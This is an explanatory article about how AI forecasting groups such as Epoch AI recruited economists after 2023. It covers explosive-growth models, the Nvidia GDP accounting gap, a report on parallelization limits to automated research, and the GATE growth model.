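# Recruitment of Economists into AI Forecasting Organizations after 2023

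## AI forecasting groups and the economics they did before 2024

AI forecasting organizations are research groups that mainly estimate when artificial intelligence will reach given abilities and what will follow. Their early evidence was mostly technical: how much computation developers use to train a model, how quickly chips improve, and how well AI systems score on tests. But predicting the effects of those abilities is largely an economic question, and so is much of predicting when they will arrive, because the pace of AI research depends on the money and labor that go into it. After 2023, several of these groups began bringing in economists as employees, part-time staff, co-authors, reviewers and grantees. By then the groups had been writing about economic growth for a couple of years, mostly from outside economics departments.

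"Economist" here means a person with graduate training in economics or an academic post in it. This excludes people who learned growth theory on the job, even if they use it well.

### The organizations and their funders

Epoch AI started work in April 2022 under the name Epoch. That June, it said it would gather data on trends in machine learning and build quantitative models of when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. For the models it planned to use "techniques from economics and statistics". The seven founders were Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Anson Ho, Marius Hobbhahn, Eduardo Infante-Roldán, Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos. Economics was one of seven fields in which they listed backgrounds, along with machine learning, statistics, forecasting, physics, computer engineering and software engineering.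 According to Epoch, Sevilla, the director, worked on statistics and technological forecasting, and Villalobos came from mathematics and computer science. In its report on 2022, Epoch counted 13 staff, the equivalent of nine full-time, and said it wanted to understand "what economic impacts we might see from advanced AI".

Nearly all the donated money came from Open Philanthropy. According to Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, which lists donations of $70,000 or more, Open Philanthropy had given about $9.1 million by the end of 2023. The only other donor listed for those years is the researcher Carl Shulman, who gave $100,000. Open Philanthropy's total has since passed $47 million, nearly half of it from a single grant in October 2026.

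Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is mainly a grantmaker. It separated from the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2017, and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It took up forecasting to help decide where its grants should go. Davidson (2021) explained in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that a working estimate of when transformative AI might arrive helps the organization weigh the risks of AI against other causes.

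Three more groups are relevant mainly after 2023. METR split off from the Alignment Research Center in late 2023 and is funded by donations. It tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. The Forecasting Research Institute, founded in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy, studies forecasting methods and collects predictions from experts and practiced forecasters. Forethought, a small research group in Oxford that took its present form after 2023, studies how very capable AI would affect society.

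### Growth economics in brief

A production function is a formula that calculates output from inputs. For a whole country, the output is GDP, and the usual inputs are capital (machines, buildings, computers), labor and the level of technology. Unlike labor, capital is what growth economists call accumulable, meaning that a society can make more of it by setting aside part of this year's output. Accumulating capital does not sustain growth by itself, because a fixed number of workers can run only so many machines, and each extra machine adds less output than the one before.

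How strict that limit is depends on how easily machines can replace people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which is the percentage by which firms change their ratio of capital to labor when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, enough machines can make up for any shortage of workers, but if it is below 1, labor limits output no matter how many machines there are.

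*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) surveyed what growth models imply if AI makes it easier to replace labor with capital. Economists measure this ease by the elasticity of substitution, which the paper put at no more than 1 today. Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia, and drafts of the survey had circulated since 2020, which the forecasters drew on. In the simplest case, machines replace workers perfectly and output is A × K + B × L, where K is capital, L is labor, B is the productivity of a worker and A is the number of machines one machine can build in a year. Reinvestment alone then gives exponential growth, and if A also keeps rising, so does the growth rate.

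Because real economies do not automate all at once, economists often model production as a long list of tasks that pass from people to machines one after another. The tasks that stay with people can become bottlenecks. Davidson explains this with a cheese sandwich, which takes three steps to make: baking the bread, making the cheese, and putting them together. Even if machines do the first two steps a thousand times faster, sandwiches are still made only as fast as a person can assemble them.

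Technology is the remaining input, and it comes from research. Using an idea does not use it up, so a design for a solar panel can serve two factories as well as one. Doubling the number of factories and workers therefore doubles output, and improving the designs as well more than doubles it. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and it is the main mechanism in most accounts of runaway growth.

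The tendency of ideas to get harder to find works against this. Semi-endogenous growth models, which the forecasters relied on heavily, capture that tendency with a single number, β. Each time technology doubles, a further 1% improvement takes 2^β times as much research. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) draws a value of β close to 3 from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on the US economy. Suppose β is 3 and 100 researchers now raise technology by 2% a year. If that pace holds, technology doubles in 35 years, and by then the same 2% takes 800 researchers. The original 100 would then raise it by only 0.25% a year.

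The effect on growth also depends on whether machines take over production or research. In the revised text of 2025, Trammell and Korinek find that machines able to do all of production, including building more machines, speed up growth under almost any standard assumptions. If machines take over only research, growth may or may not speed up, because adding more researchers at once may not make research much faster. Scarce natural resources slow growth less than one might expect. If land and minerals earn 5% of income and, after automation, capital earns practically all the rest, output grows 20 times as fast as technology improves, compared with about 1.5 times when capital earns a third. Trammell and Korinek decline to say how likely any of these scenarios is, which is what the forecasters wanted to know.

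### Could growth rise tenfold?

Open Philanthropy became interested in economics because it worried that its own AI forecasts might be wrong. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, had estimated the chance of transformative AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow 20 to 30% a year, compared with an average of about 3% so far. If economics gave good reason to rule out growth that fast, these estimates would have to be wrong.

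The job of checking went to Tom Davidson, who is not an economist. According to his introduction on the podcast of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he studied physics and philosophy at Oxford, taught science at a school in East London and worked as a data scientist at an education startup before joining Open Philanthropy.

Davidson sought to explain why income per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady 2% or so a year for 150 years, while growth in world output has sped up over 10,000 years. World output growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. He attributes the acceleration to a feedback loop in which more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. In his account, the loop broke around 1880 because people in rich countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI that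 could do human work would restore the loop, since an economy could use its output to build more AI workers, as it once used it to feed more people. He also found that models designed for the steady growth of the 20th century predict explosive growth, 30% a year or more, once capital can replace labor.

He put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 above 10%, multiplying a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than a third that it has this effect. The 10% figure is a lower bound, and elsewhere in the same report he puts his estimate at about 30%. Without such AI, he expected growth to slow, because population growth will slow over the century and the number of researchers will probably rise more slowly too.

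Academic economists were much more skeptical. In a 2018 survey of growth experts, which Davidson discusses at length, every respondent gave less than a 10% chance that income per person would grow by more than 6% a year on average. He discounted this somewhat because the respondents rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10 and the survey showed them only 20th-century data. The skepticism of Benjamin Jones, an economist whom Open Philanthropy asked to review the report, is harder to discount. He had written one of the standard models of AI and growth with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, and he called 30% growth "very unlikely".

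Jones argued partly from history. Growth before the industrial era was so close to zero that a "tenfold increase" depends entirely on the tiny starting rate one chooses. The robust historical finding is that growth can rise by about three percentage points. He also asked readers to picture 25 years of 30% growth, which by his rounding would make people a thousand times richer (exact compounding gives about 700). But he put most weight on bottlenecks. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine, yet such productivity hardly matters to GDP, because food became cheap and spending moved to things that are still hard to make. Similarly, more self-driving cars will not get anyone across town faster, and an AI scientist that needs a bigger particle collider to test its theories has to wait for someone to build it.

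Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3% growth on the same historical grounds and would have been wrong. That seems right, but it shows only that one cannot reject 30% out of hand. He also pointed out that if everyone on Earth consumed what people spending $1 million a year consume today, world income per head would rise a hundredfold without much new infrastructure. This is less convincing, because a lot of what rich households buy is well-placed land and personal service, and whether machines can supply those is in dispute. The two men disagreed mainly about how many essential tasks would resist automation and how badly those would hold back the rest, and neither had an estimate. In the report, Davidson gave a probability of less than 50% to a bottleneck preventing 30% growth, and added that he had spent very little time on the question.

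Epoch took it up two years later, when Ege Erdil, of Epoch, and Besiroglu, of Epoch and MIT FutureTech, a group that studies progress in computing, published a review of the arguments in September 2023. Erdil and Besiroglu thank Open Philanthropy for supporting the project. Open Philanthropy had also given Epoch $188,558 earlier that year. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch AI Worldview Investigations* describes the work funded by that grant only in general terms, so it is unclear whether the money paid for the paper.

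Their first argument expresses Davidson's feedback loop as an equation. If AI can do human work, labor becomes another kind of capital, and output can be written as Y = A × K^α, where A is technology and K is all machines, including AI workers. (The exponent α is written as β in the paper.) When society invests in both K and research, growth keeps accelerating if α + 1/β is greater than 1. Bloom's figures give 1/β ≈ 0.32, so α needs only to exceed 0.68. A second identical factory with identical workers should double output, which would make α equal to 1. In that case, doubling both capital and research effort eventually multiplies output by about 2.5.

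The second argument leaves out technological progress and considers only how fast an economy could build AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth passes 30% a year if one AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that society saves and invests. They put the cost at $15,000, based on chip prices at the time and a best guess about how much computation the human brain does. The required saving rate is then 20%, which is ordinary for a Western country. But the result depends heavily on the brain estimate, which is very uncertain. If an AI worker cost ten times as much, the economy would have to save everything it produces. Cheaper chips would lower the required saving rate again, so this sensitivity hardly refutes the argument.

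Erdil and Besiroglu add that automating a large share of the economy within a few years could produce very fast growth, even if that growth did not last. They then consider nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, trouble getting AI systems to do what people intend, and a preference for goods and services made by humans. They think regulation could prevent explosive growth, but that it would probably take lasting global coordination. They criticize many of the other objections for lacking numbers. In the July 2024 revision of the paper, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even" and warn against much confidence in that figure.

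### How quickly would AI go from some tasks to all of them?

If growth becomes explosive by 2100, the change could take decades or months. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which Open Philanthropy published in June 2023, Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Epoch AI staff coded the model and ran the simulations, as they explain in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

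Davidson measured progress in "effective compute", which is the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. An algorithm twice as good counts the same as twice as many chips. He guessed that training AI for all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it for 20% of them, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The time needed to cross that gap then depends on how quickly developers can improve algorithms, get better chips and increase their budgets.

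If only human effort and spending drive progress, the transition takes eight years by a rough calculation and about twelve by a more careful one. Davidson then lets AI take over part of the work, which shortens the twelve years to about five. He uses semi-endogenous growth equations to model how research effort improves algorithms and chips, and a task-based production function to model how much AI adds to that effort as it masters more tasks. Across many random draws of the uncertain inputs, the median is about three years, partly because draws in which AI is easier to build also tend to have a smaller gap. The transition takes less than ten months in a tenth of the draws and more than twelve years in another tenth.

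Most of the drop from twelve years to five comes from equations that growth economists had developed for factories and laboratories in general, which may not hold for AI research. The model also leaves out delays in putting AI to use and does not treat data as an input. Davidson widened his range partly to allow for those delays, but kept his median at three years.

### What was missing at the end of 2023

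Academic economists appear in all three works, but mostly in the acknowledgments. Korinek commented on all three, the Polish growth theorist Jakub Growiec on both of Davidson's, and Charles Jones and Dietrich Vollrath on the 2021 report. None of the four was an author. Economics remained one of several subjects at Epoch AI. Its *2023 Impact Report* counts 19 research outputs in 2023 after its previous report, on topics including training costs, algorithmic progress and the economics of AI.

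The forecasters had not won over the economics profession either. In 2021 Davidson listed "Why do experts rule out explosive growth?" as a question for further research, along with what those experts thought of his arguments. He later acknowledged in an online discussion that two of the report's reviewers gave explosive growth much lower odds than he did, and he referred readers to his written replies for why he still disagreed. Few growth economists were likely to see this exchange, which took place in review documents and forum comments.

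The shortage of measurements was probably the more serious problem, since better standing would not have fixed it. Erdil and Besiroglu had to take their figure for diminishing returns from the whole US economy, although their argument depends on research that AI would do. Davidson described the size of his effective-compute gap as very uncertain and only weakly informed by evidence. Settling the dispute with Jones over bottlenecks required an estimate of the elasticity of substitution between AI and human work, but AI was doing too little of the work to provide much evidence.

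Davidson assumed in his takeoff model that investment in AI rises once enough companies and governments grasp what is at stake. The model has no firms that compare the cost of a training run with the profit they expect from it. Davidson called this "a significant weakness of the report" and said that Epoch was working on a model with such incentives. Epoch later built GATE, which combines AI development with an economy where investment responds to expected returns.

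## Whom Epoch AI hired and what they worked on

While building a model with such incentives, Epoch AI advertised for a researcher on the economics of AI to work on it. The researcher would report to Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director. The advertisement gave no closing date, but it probably ran in 2024, because Epoch was still developing the model and Besiroglu still worked there. Epoch published the model as GATE in March 2025, and Besiroglu left that spring to help found the company Mechanize.

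The advertisement described GATE as an integrated assessment model, meaning one in which a technical process and an economy affect each other. The researcher's first duty was to develop and analyze GATE. Another was to study the economics of computing power, such as how chipmakers divide their chips among competing AI developers, and how a developer should split computing between training new models and running existing ones when the payoff is uncertain. The researcher might also investigate how rapid automation would affect employment and wages.

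Epoch expected two to four leading reports a year, which is fast by the standards of academic economics, where a paper can take years to reach a journal. Applicants needed extensive experience in economic theory and research, but Epoch did not ask for a doctorate and treated publications in economics journals as a bonus.

The salary was $110,000 to $150,000, for remote work from almost anywhere. American universities paid new assistant professors of economics roughly the same, and the richest departments paid more. Lecturers in Britain and most postdoctoral researchers earned a good deal less. So Epoch could compete for people early in their careers, especially outside the US, but it had little to attract tenured professors. It has since raised its maximum salary. Epoch AI's *Researcher / Senior Researcher*, a 2026 advertisement, offers $100,000 to $160,000 for researchers and $150,000 to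 $250,000 for senior researchers. None of the three teams it lists is an economics team, though one studies supply chains and AI companies' earnings.

### Employees and outside contributors

Epoch does not appear to have named anyone who took the advertised post. The closest match is Andrei Potlogea, a lecturer in economics at the University of Edinburgh. *GATE* (2025) credits Potlogea with technical exposition and refinements to the economic model, which is much of what the advertisement asked for. Potlogea and Ho then interpreted the model's results in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), published in Epoch's newsletter. Potlogea also co-hosted a podcast interview with the economist Luis Garicano, in which Epoch AI introduced Potlogea as an Edinburgh academic. Potlogea may have had a part-time contract, since the advertisement welcomed part-time applicants, but Epoch's pages list no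 staff title for Potlogea.

Isabel Juniewicz is the first clear case of an economist on Epoch AI's staff among the people considered here. According to Epoch AI's *Isabel Juniewicz*, she has a master's degree in economics from UCLA and became a senior researcher at Epoch after working at two related organizations, Open Philanthropy and Forethought, rather than coming from a university. Her first listed work for Epoch dates from February 26, 2026. Epoch AI's staff list, *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*, did not include her in March 2026 but listed her as a researcher by April.

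Two other employees write about economics but may not be economists in the sense used here. Daniel Carey, a researcher, is interested in the economics of transformative AI, but Epoch AI's *Daniel Carey* mentions no degree. Anson Ho, one of Epoch's founders, has written on the pay of star AI researchers, the revenues of Chinese AI companies and ways to distribute capital once machines do most work. Epoch AI's *Anson Ho* does not mention an economics degree either.

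| Person | Economics training or post | Position | Dates of listed work | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrei Potlogea | Lecturer in economics, Edinburgh | Outside contributor | 2025 | Parts of GATE; newsletter on its results |
| Isabel Juniewicz | Master's, UCLA | Employee, senior researcher | From February 2026 | Estimates of chip smuggling and AI investment; Nvidia report |
| Phil Trammell | Doctorate, Oxford | Employee, with a second post at Stanford | From June 2026; podcast guest in October 2025 | Parallelization report; Nvidia report |
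| Daniel Carey | None listed | Employee, researcher | From August 2026 | Nvidia report; report on chip supply shocks |
| Anson Ho | None listed | Employee, senior researcher | At Epoch since 2022 | Newsletters on the economics of AI; Nvidia report |

Only Juniewicz and Trammell were both economists and employees, and both seem to have arrived in 2026, well after the advertisement.

Most of the economics that Epoch's staff did in 2026 also differed from the growth modeling Epoch had advertised. Juniewicz mainly works with trade records and company accounts. In one study she compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. She concluded that the records are consistent with more than $3 billion worth of AI chips being smuggled by that route. In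 a broader report she estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, into China through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Carey used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to trace chips through whole economies. He estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the US. This method is standard in economics and suits an organization that already collected data on chips and data centers.

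### Trammell's two posts

Phil Trammell works for both Epoch and Stanford. He earned his doctorate in economics at Oxford, according to Stanford HAI's *Philip Trammell*, and was lead author on the survey of growth theory that the forecasters had drawn on. He then joined Stanford's Digital Economy Lab as a postdoctoral researcher to work with the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Charles Jones.

Epoch's own pages differ on Phil Trammell's position. Epoch AI's *Phil Trammell* lists him as a senior researcher who is also a research scholar at the Stanford lab. The biography printed with his report *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (July 2026) lists him as Head of Economics and places his time at Stanford in the past. The discrepancy about Stanford is probably the smaller one. The biography refers to his postdoctoral job, while Stanford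 University's *Philip Anthony Webb Trammell* gives his current title as Social Science Research Scholar, so he may simply have moved from one Stanford post to another. Forethought still introduced him as a Stanford postdoc in the spring of 2026, and his first written work for Epoch appeared on June 9, so he seems to have joined Epoch at about that time. There is no public information on how he divides his hours between the two employers.

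Epoch gets an economist who works with Jones, whose growth model underlies much of the earlier forecasting, and research that was already under way. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists among his projects how much research is held back by experiments that must run one after another. He had made the same point as an outside guest on Epoch's podcast in October 2025, when he said the usual assumption of unlimited parallel research "just can't be right". The report he published at Epoch nine months later develops this idea. Epoch gave him a place to publish it and an audience of forecasters, but did not suggest the subject.

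Less is documented about what Stanford gained. One of his projects with Brynjolfsson concerns which economic trends should appear at the start of a transition to full automation, and whether they are visible yet. Epoch has relevant data on chip sales and AI investment, and staff who know how to use it. His first large joint project at Epoch, with Juniewicz, Carey and Ho, was about whether official statistics would show such a trend.

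### Nvidia's missing contribution to US GDP

Companies in the US now invest about $400 billion a year in computing equipment, nearly three times as much as in 2023, yet this investment has added surprisingly little to measured growth. Analysts at J.P. Morgan and EY had attributed this to Americans buying machines made abroad. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* argued that this explanation is incomplete because much of the value of those imports comes from American chip design. It found that official figures had understated US growth over the previous year by about 0.3 percentage points. For comparison, the latest quarterly growth rate was 1.5%.

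Statisticians usually calculate GDP as domestic spending plus exports minus imports. Domestic spending covers everything Americans buy, including foreign goods, so subtracting imports should leave only what the country produced. This works as long as imports contain no value added in America, or the accounts have already counted that value as an export.

Nvidia designs chips, and contractors such as TSMC in Taiwan make and package them. Nvidia then sells the chips, still abroad, to foreign companies that build servers, and those companies sell the servers to American data center owners such as Microsoft. Suppose Nvidia pays its contractors $10,000 per chip and charges the server maker $40,000, and the data center owner pays $50,000 for the chip inside its server. Nvidia has added $30,000 of value, and the contractors and the server maker have added $10,000 each. The accounts should then look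 like the middle column below, but they look like the right-hand one.

| Entry for one chip | Correct accounts | Actual accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the US data center owner | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports of Nvidia's contribution | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports of the finished server | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Contribution to US GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

The $30,000 comes back to the US inside the price of the server, and the accounts subtract it along with the foreign value. They never added it in the first place, because each category of exports has a rule that leaves it out:

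- Goods exports come from customs records of things that cross the US border. Nvidia's chips are already abroad when it sells them.
- Exports of intellectual property require a foreign buyer to pay for the design. TSMC pays Nvidia nothing for its designs; the money goes the other way.
- Service exports do not apply, since Nvidia sells finished chips.
- A small category called merchanting covers goods that a company buys and resells abroad, but only if they stay in the same condition. Nvidia buys bare pieces of silicon and sells packaged chips.

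The totals support this reading. Exports of intellectual property rose by $45 billion between 2023 and 2025, but around 65% of the increase came from tax havens such as Ireland and Switzerland, whereas most of Nvidia's contractors are in Taiwan. Nvidia's pre-tax income in the US was about $120 billion in the year to January 2026 alone. Taiwan's GDP doesn't include the value either, because Taiwanese statisticians follow the international rule and count only what Nvidia pays local manufacturers. The value is therefore also missing from the sum of every country's GDP.

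This problem mostly doesn't affect other American companies with foreign factories. When Apple imports iPhones to sell in the US, the import figure includes only what it paid the manufacturer, so Apple's markup remains in GDP. When it sells them abroad, a foreign subsidiary usually sends the markup back to the US as a payment for intellectual property. Other American chip designers resemble Nvidia but are so much smaller that including the rest of the top five would barely change the result.

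To scale from one chip to the whole economy, the team used the operating profit Nvidia books in the US as a stand-in for the missing value. Only the increase in that profit affects growth, because a constant profit would leave GDP too low by the same amount every year and its growth rate about right. The US economy produces a little over $30 trillion a year, so 0.3 percentage points means the missing amount grew by roughly $90 to $100 billion in a year.

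The profit figure is an approximation. It overstates the gap if Nvidia imports some chips at cost, because the price at the border then excludes Nvidia's margin. But profit also excludes some American expenses, such as coordinating production and shipping, which makes the figure too low. (GDP already includes spending on chip design, as research investment.) The team does not know which error is larger. It also asked the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, to confirm the analysis. In the reply that Epoch published, the bureau explains that US customs documents lack the information needed to record such sales. This supports the accounting argument, but the 0.3 points remain Epoch's own estimate.

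The projection is much weaker. Epoch AI calculates that the understatement could approach two percentage points of growth a year by the end of 2028 if Nvidia's profits keep growing exponentially. Nvidia's US profits would then have to be rising by about $600 billion a year, and competitors and customers would have strong reasons to prevent that.

Economists have a second measure, gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and taxes instead of spending. Switching to it would include Nvidia's profits but bring in other errors, partly because people underreport their income. In the first quarter of 2026, it was 0.9% lower than GDP even with Nvidia included. A 0.3% gap in the level of GDP would be well within the usual range of error. Nvidia is unusual in how fast its share of the economy has grown.

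Goldman Sachs had already argued in September 2025 that GDP was missing much of the AI boom, for a different reason. Its economists pointed out that the statistics treat a chip as an intermediate good, which counts only when someone sells a final product containing it (Fortune, 2025). They estimated that AI had added $160 billion to the US economy since 2022, of which only $45 billion appeared in GDP, according to Business Insider's *AI's economic boost isn't showing up in GDP*. Epoch identified the missing export. The two estimates should not be added together, because both draw on the revenues or profits of the companies supplying AI hardware.

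International guidelines already recommend counting sales like Nvidia's as American goods exports. In 2014 the bureau said it had no plans to do so, because the data were hard to collect and critics objected that counting foreign-made goods as exports would undercut efforts to promote US manufacturing. The team suggests recording the markup as an export of intellectual property instead, which would avoid that objection but depart from the guidelines. Either change could take years.

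The correction shows that the AI boom has raised US output more than the official figures suggest. But the missing output comes from designing and selling AI chips, not from AI doing people's work, so the correction is only weak evidence about whether automation will lead to explosive growth.

### Would a million AI researchers get in each other's way?

Trammell's July report deals directly with growth theory. Many forecasters expect that once AI can do AI research, better algorithms will let the same chips run more AI researchers, who will find still better algorithms. This feedback loop is the simplest version of an intelligence explosion. Trammell argues that the usual models of it leave out an important factor, the number of researchers who can usefully work at the same time.

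Unlike a second factory, a second copy of a discovery adds almost nothing, so more researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results. The standard models allow for some of this, since doubling the number of researchers in them may raise the pace of progress by much less than double. But they also assume that every further doubling helps by the same proportion, which implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

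Trammell asks readers to imagine engineers trying to speed up production at a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. A good simulator of the production line would let them run tests in parallel. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", and gives Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents as another example. In the model, either the number of researchers or this technology limits progress, whichever is scarcer.

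As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that each time algorithms become twice as good, the next 1% improvement takes 1.4 times as much research. Each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If all of them can work productively, research grows faster than the difficulty does, and progress speeds up by about 40% per doubling, which is the conventional explosion. If parallelization technology improves more slowly, so that only 1.6 times as many researchers can be put to use, progress still speeds up, but by about 14% per doubling. If only 1.4 times as many can be used, the extra research just offsets the growing difficulty, and progress continues at a steady rate, though automation may still have made that rate much higher than before.

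The result weakens a common way of predicting an explosion. Forecasters compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the research effort behind them has grown, and if algorithms have improved faster, they conclude that automated research would accelerate on its own. That conclusion doesn't follow in Trammell's model. The comparison can still count against an explosion, because in the model automation doesn't produce one on fixed inputs if algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown.

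Trammell identifies two practical limits. The first is that some experiments, such as training runs, have steps that depend on earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. The second is coordination. A million AI researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and agree on where to look next. This may be much easier for them than for people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records without years of training. Trammell expects coordination to improve sharply when machines take over from people, but a finite limit would remain.

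Coordination may be the easier limit to relax. If AI systems could pass memories and internal states to each other directly, they might work almost as one mind, and the main constraint would be the time experiments take. Trammell had similarly said on the podcast that technology, from writing to the internet, has made it easier to work together throughout history, and that much larger artificial minds could do so far more quickly. A model that ignores parallelization might therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. The July report puts more weight on delay, though Trammell also lists other ways automation could speed up research. Automated researchers could develop better judgment about what to try, and they would not leave to start competing companies. Developers might eventually make them more varied in their thinking than a human team, although today's copies of one model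 tend to share the same biases.

The argument also covers only part of the case for explosive growth, because Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument, in which an economy uses its output to build ever more AI workers, does not depend on faster research.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cited the report in September, soon after it came out. Nobody has measured how quickly parallelization technology improves relative to the number of AI researchers, and theory alone is not enough to determine which of the three outcomes is likely. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model called NanoGPT more efficiently, and seeing how far each group gets in a fixed time. The fixed time helps separate the inefficiency caused by crowding from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find over a longer period. Researchers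 could then find the point at which extra agents stop helping, and repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how much that point changes.

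## GATE, the growth model Epoch AI built and had economists review

Epoch built GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, before Juniewicz and Trammell joined its staff. The *GATE* paper names six core contributors. Ege Erdil started the project, built the first prototype and developed much of the theory. Besiroglu coordinated the work, and Ho helped set parameter values and collected outside comments. Sevilla worked on the writing and engineering, and Matthew Barnett worked on the writing and parameter settings. Potlogea, the only one of the six with an academic post in economics, improved the model, which forecasters had mostly designed.

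Epoch wrote the paper with the aim of "clarifying economic concepts for the AI community" and "elucidating the technological aspects of AI development for economists". GATE's economics is fairly standard. The newer part is a detailed account of how investment buys computing power and how that computing power is used to develop AI that can do people's work. GATE also models investment incentives, which Davidson's takeoff model leaves out.

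### How the model works

GATE simulates the world economy year by year. A single imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, divides each year's output between consumption and four kinds of investment: AI chips, research on chips, research on AI algorithms, and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner knows in advance how AI will develop, and chooses the plan that gives the average household the most benefit from consumption over time. Macroeconomists often use a planner to avoid modeling companies, prices and wages.

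The first step is from investment to computing power. In 2025 a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 10^18 calculations a year. Research on chips raises that number, and research on algorithms gets more out of every calculation. Both kinds of progress follow the same equation, which for algorithms is:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

S is the efficiency of the algorithms, R is yearly spending on improving them, and θ is a constant that Epoch sets to match recent progress. To keep S growing at a steady rate, the planner has to multiply research spending by 2^(φ/λ) each time S doubles, so φ/λ equals β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The default ratio in Epoch AI's documentation is 0.8 for algorithms and 0.2 for chips, far below the 3 that Erdil and Besiroglu used for the US economy.

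The exponents in the technical paper imply values almost three times as high, because Epoch lowered λ to allow for research getting more expensive as spending rises but did not lower φ to match. For algorithms, the paper's value is above 1 and the other is below 1. If research spending grows in proportion to efficiency, progress speeds up when the value is below 1 and slows down when it is above 1.

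Buying chips quickly is also expensive, since chip factories take about two years to build. If the planner's purchases expand the world's stock of AI computing power by a fraction x in one year, each chip costs ((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / (8x) times its normal price. Chips therefore cost 3.75 times the normal price if the stock grows by half and ten times if it doubles. Each year, 30% of the stock wears out. Better algorithms improve all the chips already in use, whereas better chip designs help only with new purchases.

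The second step is from computing power to automation. The planner splits computing power between training better AI systems and running existing ones. Epoch ranks all the tasks in the economy, including physical ones, from easiest to hardest for AI, and assumes that AI can do the first 10% at the start. By default that share begins to rise once the largest training run reaches about 10^30.6 calculations, adjusted for better algorithms, and gets to 100% at 10^36.5:

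share of tasks automated = 10% + 90% × (log C − 30.6) / 5.9

C is the adjusted size of the largest training run and the logarithm is base 10, so each tenfold increase in C adds about 15 percentage points. AI systems can also do somewhat harder tasks by working on them for longer, which can make up for a training run 316 times too small. Even with this extra working time, the largest run of early 2025 would have to grow about 230-fold before AI could do more than the first 10% of tasks, and almost 5,000-fold before it could do 30%.

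Running the systems takes computing power too. An AI worker on the easiest task needs 10^15 calculations a year. One on the hardest task needs 10^24, which is about 30 H100 chips running all year with the algorithms of 2025. If a task calls for ten times as much training as the best system has had, doing it anyway takes 100 times as much computing power. A bigger training run therefore uses more computing power at the outset but reduces the amount needed for hard tasks afterward, which is the tradeoff between training and inference (running a trained system).

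The third step is from automation to output:

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

K is ordinary capital, A is technology outside computing, and T combines the work that people and AI do on all tasks. Epoch holds A constant, so AI in GATE never invents a better engine or a new drug. Growth comes from building more AI workers, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument.

How much those workers add depends on bottlenecks. Epoch sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at about 0.6, so extra work on some tasks cannot fully make up for a shortage in others. Suppose people do all the work at first, and AI then supplies unlimited work on a third of the tasks. By GATE's equations, output rises by half if the displaced workers stay idle and nearly doubles if they all move to the remaining tasks, which is the default assumption. Even at the lowest elasticity Epoch recommends, about 0.17, output rises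 by more than a third if the workers move. Bottlenecks therefore limit the gain from partial automation but still allow a large one-time jump in output, and growth is very fast if that jump takes only a few years.

In the last step, the higher output gives the planner more to spend on chips and research, and the loop starts again.

| Setting | Default | Where Epoch got it |
|---|---|---|
| World output at the start | $110 trillion a year | World Bank figure for 2023 plus 3% growth |
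| Spending on AI computing power at the start | $200 billion a year | Spending by large AI companies in 2024 |
| Efficiency growth at the start | 70% a year for algorithms, 27.5% for chips | Past progress in image and language models, and in chips |
| Training needed to automate every task | 10^36.5 calculations | Cotra's 2020 report |
| Tasks automated at the start | 10% | Share of world output spent on computing |
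| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | About 0.6 | Studies of capital and labor in the US |
| Discount rate | 5% a year | Rates that governments use |

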